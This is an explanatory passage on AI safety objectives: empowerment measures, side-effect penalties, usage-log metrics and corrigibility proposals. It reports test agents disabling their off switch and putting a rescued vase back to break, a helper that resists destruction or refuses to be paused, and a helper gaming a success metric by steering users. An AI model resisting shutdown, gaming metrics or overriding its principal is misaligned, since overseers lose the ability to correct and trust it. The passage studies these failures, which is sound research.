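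Such a rule gives the helper no guidance when the user's power will fall whatever the helper does. Suppose a flood is about to block two of the user's four exits, and the helper can save one of them. The user will have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of power if the helper acts and 1 bit if it doesn't. Both are below 2 bits, so no action is permissible, and the rule gives the helper no reason to prefer saving the exit. The rule also allows the helper to block gains in power. If the user was about to gain four new exits, the helper could prevent this without breaking the rule, because the user's power would stay at 2 bits.

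Both problems come from comparing the future with today. Researchers studying side effects had already tried the obvious alternative, which is to compare the future with what would happen if the helper did nothing.

### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argue that strict rules are too inflexible to serve as a general safeguard. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. They instead subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward, so that the agent will break an egg to make an omelette but won't break a vase to finish a second sooner.

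Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the agent's present state with a baseline state:

penalty = average over all states x of max [R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0]

R(y, x) measures how easily the agent could get from y to x. It equals 1 if the agent is already at x, and 0 if it can never get there. If an agent breaks the only vase, it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase. If it could otherwise have reached such states, and they make up half of all possible states, the penalty is 0.5 (ignoring travel time).

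Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ, the most reward it could still collect if it pursued that function instead of its task, and compares acting with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(after the action) − Qᵢ(after doing nothing) |

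The agent's reward falls by λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ after doing nothing. If three extra goals would be worth 10, 8 and 2 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 4 after acting, the penalty is 0 + 5 + 2 = 7 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.23.

The reasoning behind these penalties resembles the case for empowerment. Designers will sometimes specify the wrong reward, and an agent that has kept many goals attainable has probably kept the right one attainable. But the penalties preserve the agent's options, not the user's. If a helper with a key locks the user out of a room, the helper can still go in, so both penalties could be small.

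| Rule | Whose options | Compared with | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power must not fall | Everyone's, combined | Today's power, held forever | Losses, unless gains make up for them |
| Relative reachability | The agent's | Doing nothing | Losses |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent's | Doing nothing | Losses and gains |
| *Be Considerate* (the version described earlier) | Other people's | The starting state | Losses |

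The right-hand columns matter because a poor baseline can make an agent interfere. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, the agent could never return to a state where the sushi existed.

In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, under most versions of the penalties it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both problems. But doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the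 penalty won't stop the agent from spilling it.

Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five small grids.

| Desired behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility, losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Doesn't bump into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leaves its off switch working | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
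| Doesn't put the rescued vase back | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Doesn't stop a pallet from reaching a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch result is the most relevant to a helper. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch preserves its options, and a penalty only for losing options doesn't discourage that. Penalising gains in options does discourage it, because an agent that stays on can achieve far more than if it had done nothing and been shut down.

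The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, which used the older baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their design. The successful agent also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its grid. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch, because it compared actions only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains discourages desirable changes as well as harmful ones. A helper that opened four new doors would be penalised if it could use them too, even though an empowering helper is meant to open them.

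A penalty calculated from the user's empowerment can miss some losses. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can stay the same when an action makes one state unreachable and another reachable. Individual power can miss the same loss because it treats all goals alike. Relative reachability calculated for the user would register it, because it compares states one at a time, so a gain in one can't cancel a loss in another.

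*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts these penalties to language models. It replaces the extra goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to keep violations near a chosen rate.

### A measure from usage logs

Power can also serve as a check on a helper that has some other objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose one such check, the *satisfaction floor*, which is a minimum for goal revelation, the amount an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Operators could calculate this floor from records of how people use a system.

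The calculation uses two rates. The first, p, is the share of sessions in which users reach the goal they were pursuing. The second, q, is how often a session would meet a goal by chance, which is the average number of listed goals that a session meets, divided by the number on the list, N. Then

floor = p × log₂ (p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂ [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Suppose there are four possible goals, users succeed 90% of the time, and each session meets one goal on average. Then q is ¼ and the floor is

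0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.75) ≈ 1.37 bits

out of a possible 2.

| Users who reach their goal | Goals met per session | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.37 bits |
| 90% | 2 | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 0.42 bits |

In the second row, the system meets half the goals on the list whatever the user wants, so a success is weaker evidence of the user's control. The last row shows that the floor can also rise above zero when users always get something they didn't ask for, as with crossed wires, because their results still carry information about their goals. An operator therefore has to check that p is greater than q before treating a higher floor as a good sign.

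Calculating individual power requires predicting how people would pursue goals they don't have, but the satisfaction floor can be calculated from records of what happened, once someone has labeled each session with the goal the user was pursuing and the goals it met. The result depends on those labels, the list of goals and how the operator divides activity into sessions. The calculation also assumes every goal is equally likely. If people stop attempting things the system does badly, the success rate may rise even though they can do less than before.

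An operator also can't tell from ordinary logs what people could do without the helper, but could find out by recording some sessions with it switched off. If success fell from 90% to 60% in the example, the floor would fall from 1.37 bits to about 0.40, a sign that users had come to depend on the helper or had never been able to manage alone.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a helper on this number, because rewarding a system for raising a measurement corrupts the measurement. For example, a helper could raise p by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. The success rate would still be accurate, but it would no longer indicate how much control people had. Keeping the number out of training makes it more trustworthy, but monitoring it protects people only if they can still change or stop the helper when the number falls.

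### Whether correctability comes with the objective

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the usual definition of this ability, from Soares and colleagues (2015). An AI system is *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite the incentives a rational agent has to resist being shut down or modified.

In the 2024 essay series *CAST* ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making corrigibility the system's only goal. He argues that training it as one of many desirable properties is probably a bad idea, because other goals give a system reasons to resist shutdown, and those reasons can outweigh its corrigibility.

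*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes the AI's goal as empowering its *principal* (the person or group it answers to) to guide, correct and control it. This is also an empowerment objective, but it concerns power over the AI. Expanding the principal's other options matters only if it helps the principal stay in charge or the principal has asked for it.

One of their examples explains why such an AI would do ordinary work. If the principal tells it to draw cats, it does so even though the pictures don't make it easier to correct. Spoken orders are one of the principal's means of correcting the AI, and ignoring even one order would weaken that means. In another example, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. That counts as a failure because the AI was pursuing something other than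 the principal's control. An empowering helper that counts everybody's power might well have donated the cans too.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, interviewed Harms in October 2025 and noted in his introduction that essentially no empirical work had followed.

Potham also co-wrote *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, in which corrigibility is instead supposed to emerge from the wider goal of human power. The helper asks for confirmation, follows orders and makes its behaviour predictable because doing so helps people reach their goals. But according to the same paper, the helper will usually prevent its own destruction and will sometimes refuse to be paused.

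The empowering helper accepts a correction when it calculates that this will leave people with enough power, which is a weaker property than the one Soares and colleagues defined. The calculation is least reliable when people most need to correct the helper. Suppose the helper believes it adds 10 bits to a user's power when it is really taking 1 bit away. The user has a good reason to switch it off, but the helper would count that as a serious loss of the user's power. A more accurate measure would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't make the helper accept correction in the remaining ones.

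So a designer who wants a helper that people can always correct has to require this separately. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to do so for nearly any goal. At each step, the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, and it doesn't plan beyond that step. Since the prediction assumes that no change will happen, the agent gains nothing by preventing one. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in small grids and in language models given the method in their prompts. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), proves that one specially designed agent stays corrigible in a broad range of simplified worlds.

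Applied to an empowering helper, Hudson's approach would score each action by the power people would have if nobody interfered with the helper. Pausing the helper would then no longer lower its score, however much people relied on it. This makes the helper easier to stop, but people would still lose its help, and the method doesn't reduce their dependence on it.

Correctability also leaves open who does the correcting. Potham and Harms give an example in which an AI counts as not corrigible because it refuses its principal's order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. A perfectly corrigible helper would therefore give bystanders no protection from its principal. Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals and adding technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Limits outside the AI, such as an output filter, needn't compete with its goal, but limits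 that developers train into the AI become the kind of additional goal that Harms warned against.
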